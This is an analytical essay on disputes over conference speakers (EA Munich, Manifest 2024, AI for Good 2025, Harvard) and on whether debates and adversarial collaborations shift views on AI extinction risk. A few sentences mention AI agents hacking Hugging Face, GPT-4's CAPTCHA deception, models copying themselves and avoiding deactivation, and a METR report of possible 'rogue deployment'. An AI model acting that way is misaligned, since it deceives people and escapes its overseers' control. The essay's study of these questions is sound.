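In July 2020, eight volunteers from an effective altruism group in Munich invited Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, to speak in August. He agreed to talk about reforming tort law, the rules on when people must pay for harm they cause. The volunteers expected 25 to 30 people. They learned about Hanson's controversial writings only after they had announced the talk. Nobody objected to his views on AI. He had argued with Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly AI might overtake humanity, and thought it would happen gradually, if at all.

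On 4 August, while the volunteers were advertising the talk at other institutions, someone pointed them to Hanson's writings on rape and the "redistribution" of sex, and to criticism of those writings. There was also a disputed tweet about Juneteenth, the American holiday that marks the end of slavery. The volunteers asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups, and its staff said either decision could be reasonable. The volunteers then voted six to one, with one neutral, to cancel the talk.

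In a public statement, EA Munich (2020) gave three reasons for its decision, but acknowledged that the organisers disagreed about how strong they were. The first was that people might associate Hanson's remarks with effective altruism, which mattered because the group often introduced newcomers to the movement. The volunteers also doubted that they could moderate the event well. Finally, they feared that readers would take his hypotheticals as advice, or give them more credit because of his high status.

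This last worry resembles Levy's argument that an invitation is evidence of a speaker's credibility. But Levy was writing about people who come to argue for a false view, whereas Hanson was coming to argue about tort law. His invitation would have been evidence of his credibility as a thinker in general, which is a much weaker reason to withdraw it.

The volunteers admitted that they had no way to vet speakers before contacting them, and that they should have talked to Hanson sooner. They planned a discussion of "cancel culture" for existing members instead, and linked to a 2019 recording of Hanson presenting his proposal on tort law. The audience therefore lost little information, but they did lose the chance to question him.

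Many people attacked the decision on Twitter, and one critic in the effective altruism movement wrote a long essay against it. He argued that the movement had grown out of ideas that offended people at first, such as taking a highly paid job to give the money away, and that it would miss the next such idea if it shunned people for causing offence. He also pointed out that even those who wanted limits on discussion had only proposed keeping some topics out of some places, not barring a person from one topic for having written about another.

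A CEA employee, speaking for himself, was more sympathetic to the volunteers. He thought groups should generally choose speakers for their best ideas rather than their worst, and he considered a hostile *Slate* article about Hanson uncharitable. But he also thought that if most members of a small group don't want to hear someone, that is a good reason not to host him, and the smaller the group, the stronger the reason. This argument is convincing for a club but fits Munich less well, because only the eight organisers voted, not the 25 to 30 people they expected to attend, so the vote doesn't show what the audience wanted.

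People still disagree about what drove the decision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, took part in a later debriefing with the volunteers. He said almost all the concerns they raised were about how outsiders would react, and one of the main concerns was that activists would disrupt the talk. Activists in German-speaking countries had tried to block access to talks by the philosopher Peter Singer, and had once assaulted him. One of the Munich organisers confirmed that he had thought first of Singer's experience. Habryka recalled that basically all the organisers who spoke at the debriefing would have liked to hear Hanson themselves.

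The volunteers did not mention disruption in their statement. Habryka opposed the cancellation, so he had a reason to remember the fear of outsiders more vividly than the dislike of Hanson's remarks. But the organiser's comment supports his account, and the first reason the volunteers published was about what other people would think. Fear of outsiders was probably a major factor, and if the volunteers had said so, readers could have suggested a more secure venue.

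Habryka thought it 85% to 90% likely that the situation was, in effect, blackmail. One organisation had told the volunteers it would end its affiliation with them if Hanson spoke, though the volunteers said this had played no substantial part in their decision. Another commenter replied that people should distinguish threats from warnings. A group is giving a warning if it would leave anyway because it doesn't want to be associated with the speaker, and in that case a compromise is worth looking for. If it announces a penalty only to force a change, it is making a threat, and giving in will encourage others. The organisation's message could easily have been a warning. Blocking the entrance to a talk is different, because it prevents other people from attending, however sincere the protesters are.

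### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. About 600 people attended it in Berkeley in June 2024. Its website listed 57 speakers, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Hanson and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Austin Chen, one of the three main organisers, invited about two-thirds of the guests.

A week later, the *Guardian* reported that several speakers had ties to racist or eugenicist ideas. One was the political writer Richard Hanania, who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. An attendee made a similar complaint, using a pseudonym for fear of harming future dealings with the community. The attendee counted eight special guests at Manifest and a related event who favoured eugenics or argued for innate differences between races. The attendee thought these guests had attracted ticket buyers who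 came mainly for those subjects, and that effective altruists should keep more distance from such events. But the attendee also found people extremely friendly and had a good time overall.

The organisers knew about the problem in advance. Chen had to defend inviting Hanania the year before. A couple of months before the 2024 festival, he and his colleagues worried that they had invited too many controversial people and that reasonable guests might stay away. They decided to add speakers who were "warm, kind and gracious" and dropped nobody. They did refuse entry to a short list of people, but for past misconduct in the community rather than for their opinions.

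Chen wanted speakers to be notable, have something interesting to share and be enjoyable for attendees to hear. These qualities mattered more to him than a spotless record. He had invited Hanania for supporting prediction markets, though he found some of Hanania's posts distasteful. In defending the programme, he named seven guests, about one in eight of those on the website, and explained why each was chosen. His reasons differ from guest to guest, but critics could reasonably see a pattern in that many cases.

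He invited one of the seven, Brian Chau, largely because of his view on AI. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, an accelerationist non-profit. Chen was unsure whether the world should pause AI development or speed it up, and he wanted Chau to debate Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, which Chau did at the festival. When the *Guardian* criticised Chau's invitation, it cited his online comments about race and sex, not his wish to accelerate AI. Chen might have avoided the objection and still held the debate by inviting another accelerationist, if one as willing and able was available.

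People who filled in the feedback form gave the festival an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but that average leaves out anyone who stayed away. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank wrote that he would normally be enthusiastic about such an event, but did not go because of guests like these. A Black attendee nearly stayed away because of Hanania, and then overheard an uncomfortable conversation about race. The attendee still had fun, but thought many others would not have. These two accounts show that the loss Xin describes is real, but not how many people the festival lost.

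Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) called the *Guardian*'s report "truly lamentable journalism". The newspaper had wrongly described Manifund, a grant programme, as a prediction market, made several mistakes about who owned the venue and who had paid for it, and taken nearly two days to correct them all. These errors are embarrassing, but they have no bearing on what the speakers had said or whether they should have been there.

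Quillette's point about the word "eugenics" is better. Many people use it to mean forced sterilisation and murder, but Jonathan Anomaly, whom the *Guardian* called a eugenicist, uses it for voluntary choices such as screening embryos. Readers who saw only the label could have badly misjudged his position. Still, Chen had invited him because of a talk on embryo screening, so in his case the organisers could not say that the controversy was unrelated to why he was invited.

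The defence of Chau is weaker. Quillette conceded that he had made a false accusation against George Floyd, whom a policeman murdered in 2020, but dismissed the error as not very meaningful. It also noted that the journalist who collected Chau's remarks had a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy. The funding is a reason to check the quotations, but it doesn't make them less accurate.

### AI for Good, 2025

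The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. It invited Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to give a keynote at the July 2025 summit. Her talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems.

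In this case the organisers objected. According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, they did so only two hours before she was due on stage, although she had submitted her abstract more than a month before the event and her slides a week before. They told her to either cut material or turn the keynote into an informal conversation without slides. She removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and changed "genocide" to "war crimes".

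Goudarzi (2025) interviewed Birhane that week for *AI for good, with caveats* and got more detail. Birhane had also removed a slide connecting Meta with illegal downloading of data. The last dispute was over a slide that called for no AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to remove it, or to add hundreds of other logos so that it didn't single out those five. She refused, and they told her to withdraw. About ten minutes later they changed their minds, and she gave the talk with the slide in it.

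The ITU said in a reply printed by Coda Story that speakers were free to give their own opinions on technology's role in society, but it did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody had contacted her or apologised. She published both the original and the censored slides. The official video is missing the first five or six minutes of the talk, and she says the organisers never explained why. MozFest, a festival about technology and society, later invited her to give the full version, according to Computer Says Maybe's *Abeba Birhane*.

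The organisers' motives are uncertain. Birhane believes they wanted to protect technology companies. Of the 82 main-stage speakers she counted, 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. But a UN agency might also be reluctant to let a speaker accuse a member state of genocide from its main stage. That could explain the cuts about Gaza and Israel, but not the objection to a slide about Meta's downloads, so concern for companies probably played some part.

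Birhane suspects that the organisers relented because another speaker, who happened to be there, casually suggested that she could talk to the *New York Times*. If she is right, fear of bad publicity kept disputed material in a talk in Geneva, although in Munich it contributed to a speaker's exclusion.

The organisers allowed some criticism of AI. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises the keynote, including her claims that firms pass off human labour as AI and that welfare algorithms consistently harm marginalised people. The ITU also announced both Bengio and LeCun as speakers at the summit, by video link, so views on extinction do not seem to have kept people from speaking. A year later, in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), civil society groups and individuals were still pressing the ITU for "meaningful" participation, this time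 in its new AI for Good Global Commission. The letter also praised the agency's leadership on AI.

### The "Worthy Successor" symposium, 2025

Many people find Faggella's hope for an AI successor to humanity repugnant. In September 2025 he held his second symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the event.

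Faggella spoke in favour of the idea, but he also invited Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wants AI to remain a tool. He told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Inviting Carson counts in Faggella's favour, since the organiser of a private gathering does not have to invite an opponent.

Nobody seems to have campaigned to stop the event, but its organisers expected hostility. They admitted guests by invitation only, and to attend, Vox's reporter had to agree not to name anyone quoted except the keynote speakers. Faggella had set up his own conference, so he didn't have to persuade a conference chair that his subject was respectable.

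Vox's account, published in May 2026, accepts that the successionists ask a real question about what people want their species to become, but finds their answer dangerous and calls for a new humanism to compete with it. It also claims that successionism "is not a fringe view", because employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American policy. But attending an event doesn't mean agreeing with it, as Carson shows. Some guests called themselves transhumanists and hoped that humans would survive in an altered form. Even if the view was common among the guests, it could be very rare in the companies they work for.

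One researcher at a leading AI company said over drinks that he would accept human extinction, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. The rule against naming people probably made him more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from asking his employer about the remark or finding out whether his colleagues agree.

### Two technology executives

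Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence announced Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a keynote speaker for a 2019 conference on AI ethics, policy and governance. The Verge reported that Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist, had written an open letter asking the institute to withdraw the invitation, and that more than 40 people had signed it with him. Among other things, they objected to how Schmidt had handled accusations of sexual misconduct at Google and to his tolerance of Chinese censorship.

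This objection was closer to the subject of the conference than the one in Munich, because how Schmidt ran a technology company is relevant to a talk on the ethics of technology. It was also at least as good a reason to ask him tough questions as to drop him. Someone could have asked Schmidt publicly about China, but there would have been little point in asking Hanson about his tweets after a talk on tort law.

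In 2026 the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard listed Amjad Masad as a speaker at an AI conference at Harvard Business School on 14 and 15 May. Masad runs Replit, whose AI agent writes software from plain-language instructions. In April the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, attacked the invitation because of his social media posts about Israel, in *Harvard Business School Is ‘Thrilled To Welcome’ Keffiyeh-Wearing Israel-Demonizer* (2026).

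Harvard then cancelled the whole conference. The organisers said in *Leading with AI 2026* (Harvard's AI Institute, 2026) that too few people had registered and that they would try other formats. They did not mention Masad. Their explanation is plausible, because conferences do sometimes attract too few people and this one was open only to alumni and invited guests. The timing also suggests that the criticism could have been the real reason, and cancelling an entire event spares organisers from having to explain why they dropped one speaker. Registration figures from before and after the article would be much better evidence than the timing.

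### Did anyone lose a platform over AI risk?

| Event | Subject | What critics or organisers objected to | Did the objection concern the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2019 | AI ethics and policy | Schmidt's conduct at Google | Partly |
| EA Munich, 2020 | Tort law | Hanson's writings on sex and a tweet about Juneteenth | No |
| Manifest, 2024 | Mostly forecasting, with AI and many other topics | Some guests' statements on race, sex and eugenics | For a few guests |
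| AI for Good, 2025 | Harm from AI | Birhane's slides on Gaza and named companies | Yes |
| "Worthy Successor", 2025 | Replacing humanity with AI | No known attempt to stop it | – |
| Harvard, 2026 | AI in business | Masad's posts about Israel | No |

All five disputes were about race, sex, war or corporate power. Birhane's talk was about AI, but the organisers were worried about which country and companies she accused, not her views on the risk of extinction from AI. As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an organiser withdrawing an invitation because of a speaker's views on that risk.

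People with very unpopular opinions on that question do get invited to speak. In December 2025 Yampolskiy told the Sydney Dialogue, a technology and security conference, that nobody can indefinitely control something much smarter than themselves. According to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), he shared the stage with Daisy McGregor, who leads Anthropic's policy work in Britain and is less worried than she used to be. In March 2026 Soares presented the thesis of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky at a lunchtime event, advertised in Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026). But neither event was a machine-learning conference, so these invitations don't show how the chairs of such a conference would treat either man.

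Some groups have invited people who attack their central beliefs. Effective Altruism Denmark's *Phil Torres on Against Longtermism* announced that the group was "absolutely delighted" to host Torres, who would argue that longtermism is more dangerous than the risks it warns about. In the argument over Manifest, one member of the community wrote that he would put Torres on the programme of a major effective altruism event, despite believing that Torres often argues in bad faith. Another said inviting Torres would make them sad.

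Five disputes are too few to show that people never lose a platform over AI risk. If 45% of all disputes about speakers in this field were really about AI risk, a random sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Even a random sample of this size could therefore only rule out a share above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These five are not a random sample, because they all reached the press or a public forum, and a newspaper is far more likely to report a quarrel about race or war than one about the probability of extinction. There would also be no public record of an organiser quietly turning a speaker away by saying the programme was full.

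Withdrawals over AI risk are also likely to be rare for a simpler reason. Organisers usually withdraw an invitation because they have learned of something they missed when they sent it, such as an old tweet. But Yudkowsky is famous for his views on extinction, so an organiser who finds them unacceptable won't invite him in the first place. Even if every large machine-learning conference avoided people who think extinction is nearly certain, there would be hardly any withdrawn invitations to report.

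The Munich case shows that the same thing can happen with other kinds of controversy. One commenter observed that if the volunteers had found Hanson's writings before they contacted him, they would presumably not have invited him, and nobody would have known. The volunteers promised to check for controversies in future, which is sensible and kinder to speakers than a public withdrawal, but it means the next person they rule out won't appear in any list of cases.

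There is some evidence that organisers invite people based on their opinions. None of the risk estimates published from the February 2026 safety summit was below 5%. One researcher complained that the organisers had chosen guests from a single cluster of opinion, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the guests leaned that way but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk.

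That defence is reasonable up to a point, since a meeting on how to reduce a danger can't spend all its time on whether the danger exists. Another commenter suggested a better test of variety, which was whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the prevailing view from each school of thought. He thought Elmore was probably the sharpest critic from the campaign to pause AI, for example. He didn't know the full guest list, but he guessed that the summit would get a medium score.

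Opponents of AI safety research also organise their own events. In October 2026 researchers met at the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) to "characterise, map, and critique" the field. They are entitled to a workshop on their own subject, as Faggella is to his symposium. But when each side holds its own events, organisers don't need to exclude anyone, and their opponents may never ask for a place. The Curve is an exception because it deliberately brings opposing camps together.

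The format organisers offer can also affect who agrees to speak. Birhane told Goudarzi that AI for Good had invited her every year to join an informal panel, and that she had always declined because she didn't think it worth her time. She came in 2025 only because the organisers offered her a keynote. The summit would therefore seem to have welcomed her criticism for years if we counted invitations, but only since 2025 if we counted keynotes.

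Conference chairs could provide much better evidence by keeping their longlists of possible speakers and recording the reason for each rejection. Researchers could then check whether chairs reject people with extreme views on AI risk more often than others with similar achievements. They would need that comparison because a chair who rejects someone for an opinion may write only "not a good fit".

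## Do debates and joint projects between opponents change minds?

Organisers bring opponents together for different reasons. A public debate is for the audience, while a joint research project is mainly for the people in it. A closed meeting should let participants say what they wouldn't say on a stage. Changing minds is only one possible aim, and people working on a joint project may still find out what they disagree about even if none of them changes their mind.

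### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto for a debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to the series' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio argued for it alongside Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

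At the start, the audience backed the motion by 67% to 33%, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email. The first published figures were 61% to 39%, but one of von Wendt's readers later quoted 64% to 36% from the organisers' page. Global Nerdy, a personal blog, reports that the sceptics gained 4% and won. They won because the series judges a debate by the change in the vote, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

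A shift that small shows very little. Nobody has said how many people answered the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. They may not have been a random sample, either. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but 35% of the motion's supporters replied and 40% of its opponents did. The supporters' share would then be

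(0.35 × 67) / (0.35 × 67 + 0.40 × 33) ≈ 64%

The totals also don't show how many people switched each way. The same net change could come from three people in every hundred switching sides, or from twenty switching one way and seventeen the other. One of von Wendt's readers agreed with LeCun and Mitchell beforehand but moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points the reader already knew. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a debate about AI, so even a perfect count would be a poor guide to the public.

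Votes against the motion are hard to interpret because LeCun and Mitchell opposed it for conflicting reasons. LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought people would keep it docile, while Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. The vote didn't distinguish people persuaded by LeCun from those persuaded by Mitchell.

Another writer, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, noticed five ways the speakers talked past each other. The most interesting was that they used "threat" differently. LeCun thought there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that someone would make AI safe. Similarly, a water engineer can call cholera a threat to a city while a resident says it isn't one because the engineer keeps the water clean.

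The speakers also kept returning to how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the motion set no date and named no type of AI. They moved from whether the danger exists to which policies would be good. Mitchell argued that the subject distracts people from present harms, which could be true even if the danger is real. Finally, both sides relied partly on creating the right impression, which may be good debating but doesn't help an audience work out who is right.

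### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched each person's answers from before and after the event, which avoided one of the Munk Debate's problems. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case for near-certain extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions afterward.

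About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

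| How much they had heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level", by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is good evidence that the audience moved towards the speaker's view, and that newcomers moved most, but weaker evidence that his arguments were the reason. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

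The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity, but people may also become more confident because they have heard a fluent case without an equally fluent reply. A sceptic as practised as Soares might have moved the same newcomers' estimates the other way. Repeating the event with such a speaker, and surveying everyone again a month later, would show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much lasted.

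It may matter whether people hear both sides. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a short machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who read counterarguments as well as the arguments for AI risk lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer each one.

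### Rebutting a dissenter in public

Psychologists have better experiments on subjects where the science is settled. Schmid and Betsch (2019) ran six, mostly about vaccination, for *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*. Audiences' attitudes to vaccination were least favorable when nobody answered a speaker who denied the science. Giving the facts helped, and so did pointing out the speaker's rhetorical techniques, such as citing fake experts or demanding impossible certainty. Doing both worked no better than doing one, and the experiments showed no sign that rebuttal backfired.

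An organiser who has already decided to host a dissenter should therefore make sure that someone answers him. Levy could still be right that a rebuttal can't cancel the credibility an invitation gives, because the experiments measured what people thought of vaccination, not of the speaker.

The rest is hard to apply to debates about extinction. Schmid and Betsch could count a shift towards vaccination as a success because they knew which side had the evidence. Nobody knows which way an audience should shift after hearing Yudkowsky or LeCun. Pointing out rhetorical techniques could even make the discussion worse, because each side could accuse the other of demanding impossible certainty. Sceptics ask for a tested model of how extinction would happen, and worried researchers ask for proof that a superhuman system would be safe.

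The experiments are more useful for narrower claims that people can check. If a speaker denies that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, or describes GPT-4's trick with the CAPTCHA as if its testers had played no part, somebody should correct the mistake during the session.

Private conversation can also change beliefs that seem fixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a chatbot gave believers in conspiracy theories evidence tailored to their beliefs. This reduced those beliefs substantially, and the effect lasted. The follow-up found that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. But again the believers had got facts wrong, whereas opponents on AI risk can tailor their arguments to each other for weeks and still have no decisive fact to offer.

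### Eight weeks of looking for the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opponents together for extended debate. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, because nobody could soon prove their long-range forecasts wrong.

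Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged enough, or hadn't met good advocates of the worried side. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on how to find and test the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these worried participants.

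The median sceptic worked for 80 hours over the eight weeks, and the median worried participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for the source of their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse so deep that it lasts a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because a permanent loss of control that left most people alive and the economy running wouldn't count. The table gives each group's median answers.

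| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
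| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates never overlapped. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the other group gave 2.4%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public responded to AI that spring, not to anything a sceptic had told them. Another lowered the estimate by moving some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which is also a bad outcome.

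Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. They are mostly right, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics left out a point when they summarised the worried side's case. It was the first point on the worried participants' own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

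Missing this point mattered because the sceptics' main argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Multiplying the probabilities of five steps that are each 90% likely gives 59%, whether the steps lead to extinction or to survival. A person's conclusion therefore depends a lot on which outcome they expect by default. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

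### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent longer on four. For each, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Their risk estimate for a "no" can be calculated from those two figures and their current estimate of the risk.

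A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely to surprise someone. An event that would terrify a sceptic is worth little as a crux if she gives it one chance in ten thousand. To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each should change a person's estimate on average, and also how much it should narrow the gap between two people:

expected gap = P(yes) × gap if yes + P(no) × gap if no

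Their best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
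|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance of "yes" and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22.17% by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

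So the answer should bring Blake and Yael only about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues' measure is logarithmic, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%. By that measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. It was still the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

Blake and Yael would also probably come closer only if nothing happened and Yael became less worried. If the evaluators found the abilities, the two would disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate would rise sharply and Blake's would hardly change. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

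The best single question explained about 5% to 10% of the gap between the groups. This is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is a better than 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already a 0.1% risk. A very confident person can therefore be completely open to evidence and still expect to learn little from any question.

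Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the worried participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. This could be sensible, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing their estimates. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, new evidence may take a long time to change anyone's mind. Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. For example, average American economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 would not have changed the extinction estimate of the median member of either group.

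Much of the gap between the groups was about what happens after 2030. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work this century. Their estimates of when it would become the main force shaping the future differed by about four hundred years, but they disagreed much less about whether something very bad would happen within a thousand years. That last comparison slightly overstates their agreement, because the very bad outcomes included a severe fall in human well-being as well as extinction.

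A small change of opinion is fairly normal for projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held. Those scholars could often run a study together, while Blake and Yael mostly have to wait for evidence.

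### Who has been right so far?

No one seems to have published scores for the 2023 project's forecasts, most of which will be settled in 2030. The closest equivalent is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament. Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI progress, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

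This favours the more worried group on the speed of AI progress, though four results that all surprised people in the same direction provide less evidence than four separate tests would. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so neither side can yet use the tournament to claim that better forecasters share its view of extinction.

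The strongest crux from 2023 is still unresolved, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", with agents running without people's knowledge. Specialists and superforecasters do agree about lesser harm, since both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 thought that AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050.

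### What people say behind closed doors

The Curve's organisers invite people from opposing camps and, unlike the Munk Debates, put many of them into small groups instead of on a stage. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may not reveal outside the room who said what.

The rule makes it easier to speak candidly. A laboratory employee can express doubts about her company's plan without contradicting her managers in public, and a sceptic can admit that an argument troubles him without seeing it posted on X. The speakers at The Curve who suggested limiting the intelligence of future systems might not have done so on the record.

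But outsiders can't compare those remarks with what the same companies tell lawmakers, or ask the speakers to defend them. Private candour also does little about the self-censorship that makes a field look more united than it is, because although the guests may discover that others share their doubts, people who weren't there still don't hear them.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a public discussion, the "AI Triad", between three camps instead of two. The third camp, sceptics who stress inequality, can question assumptions the other two share, such as that very powerful AI is coming and the only dispute is how fast to build it. Speakers at a public event have to be more careful about what they admit, but anyone can later hold them to what they said.

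Neither event seems to have before-and-after figures, and praise from guests can't replace them. Manifest's high ratings show that visitors enjoyed the festival, but they don't show whether anyone understood an opponent better by the end.

The Curve's organisers could measure this without breaking their own rule. They could ask guests for an anonymous estimate of the risk and a short summary of the best case against it, both on arrival and before they leave, using a private code to match each guest's answers. People who hold the opposing view could then grade the summaries without knowing who wrote them or when. The organisers could also randomly assign guests to spend an afternoon either in small mixed groups or hearing the same arguments as lectures, to find out whether the small groups make any difference.
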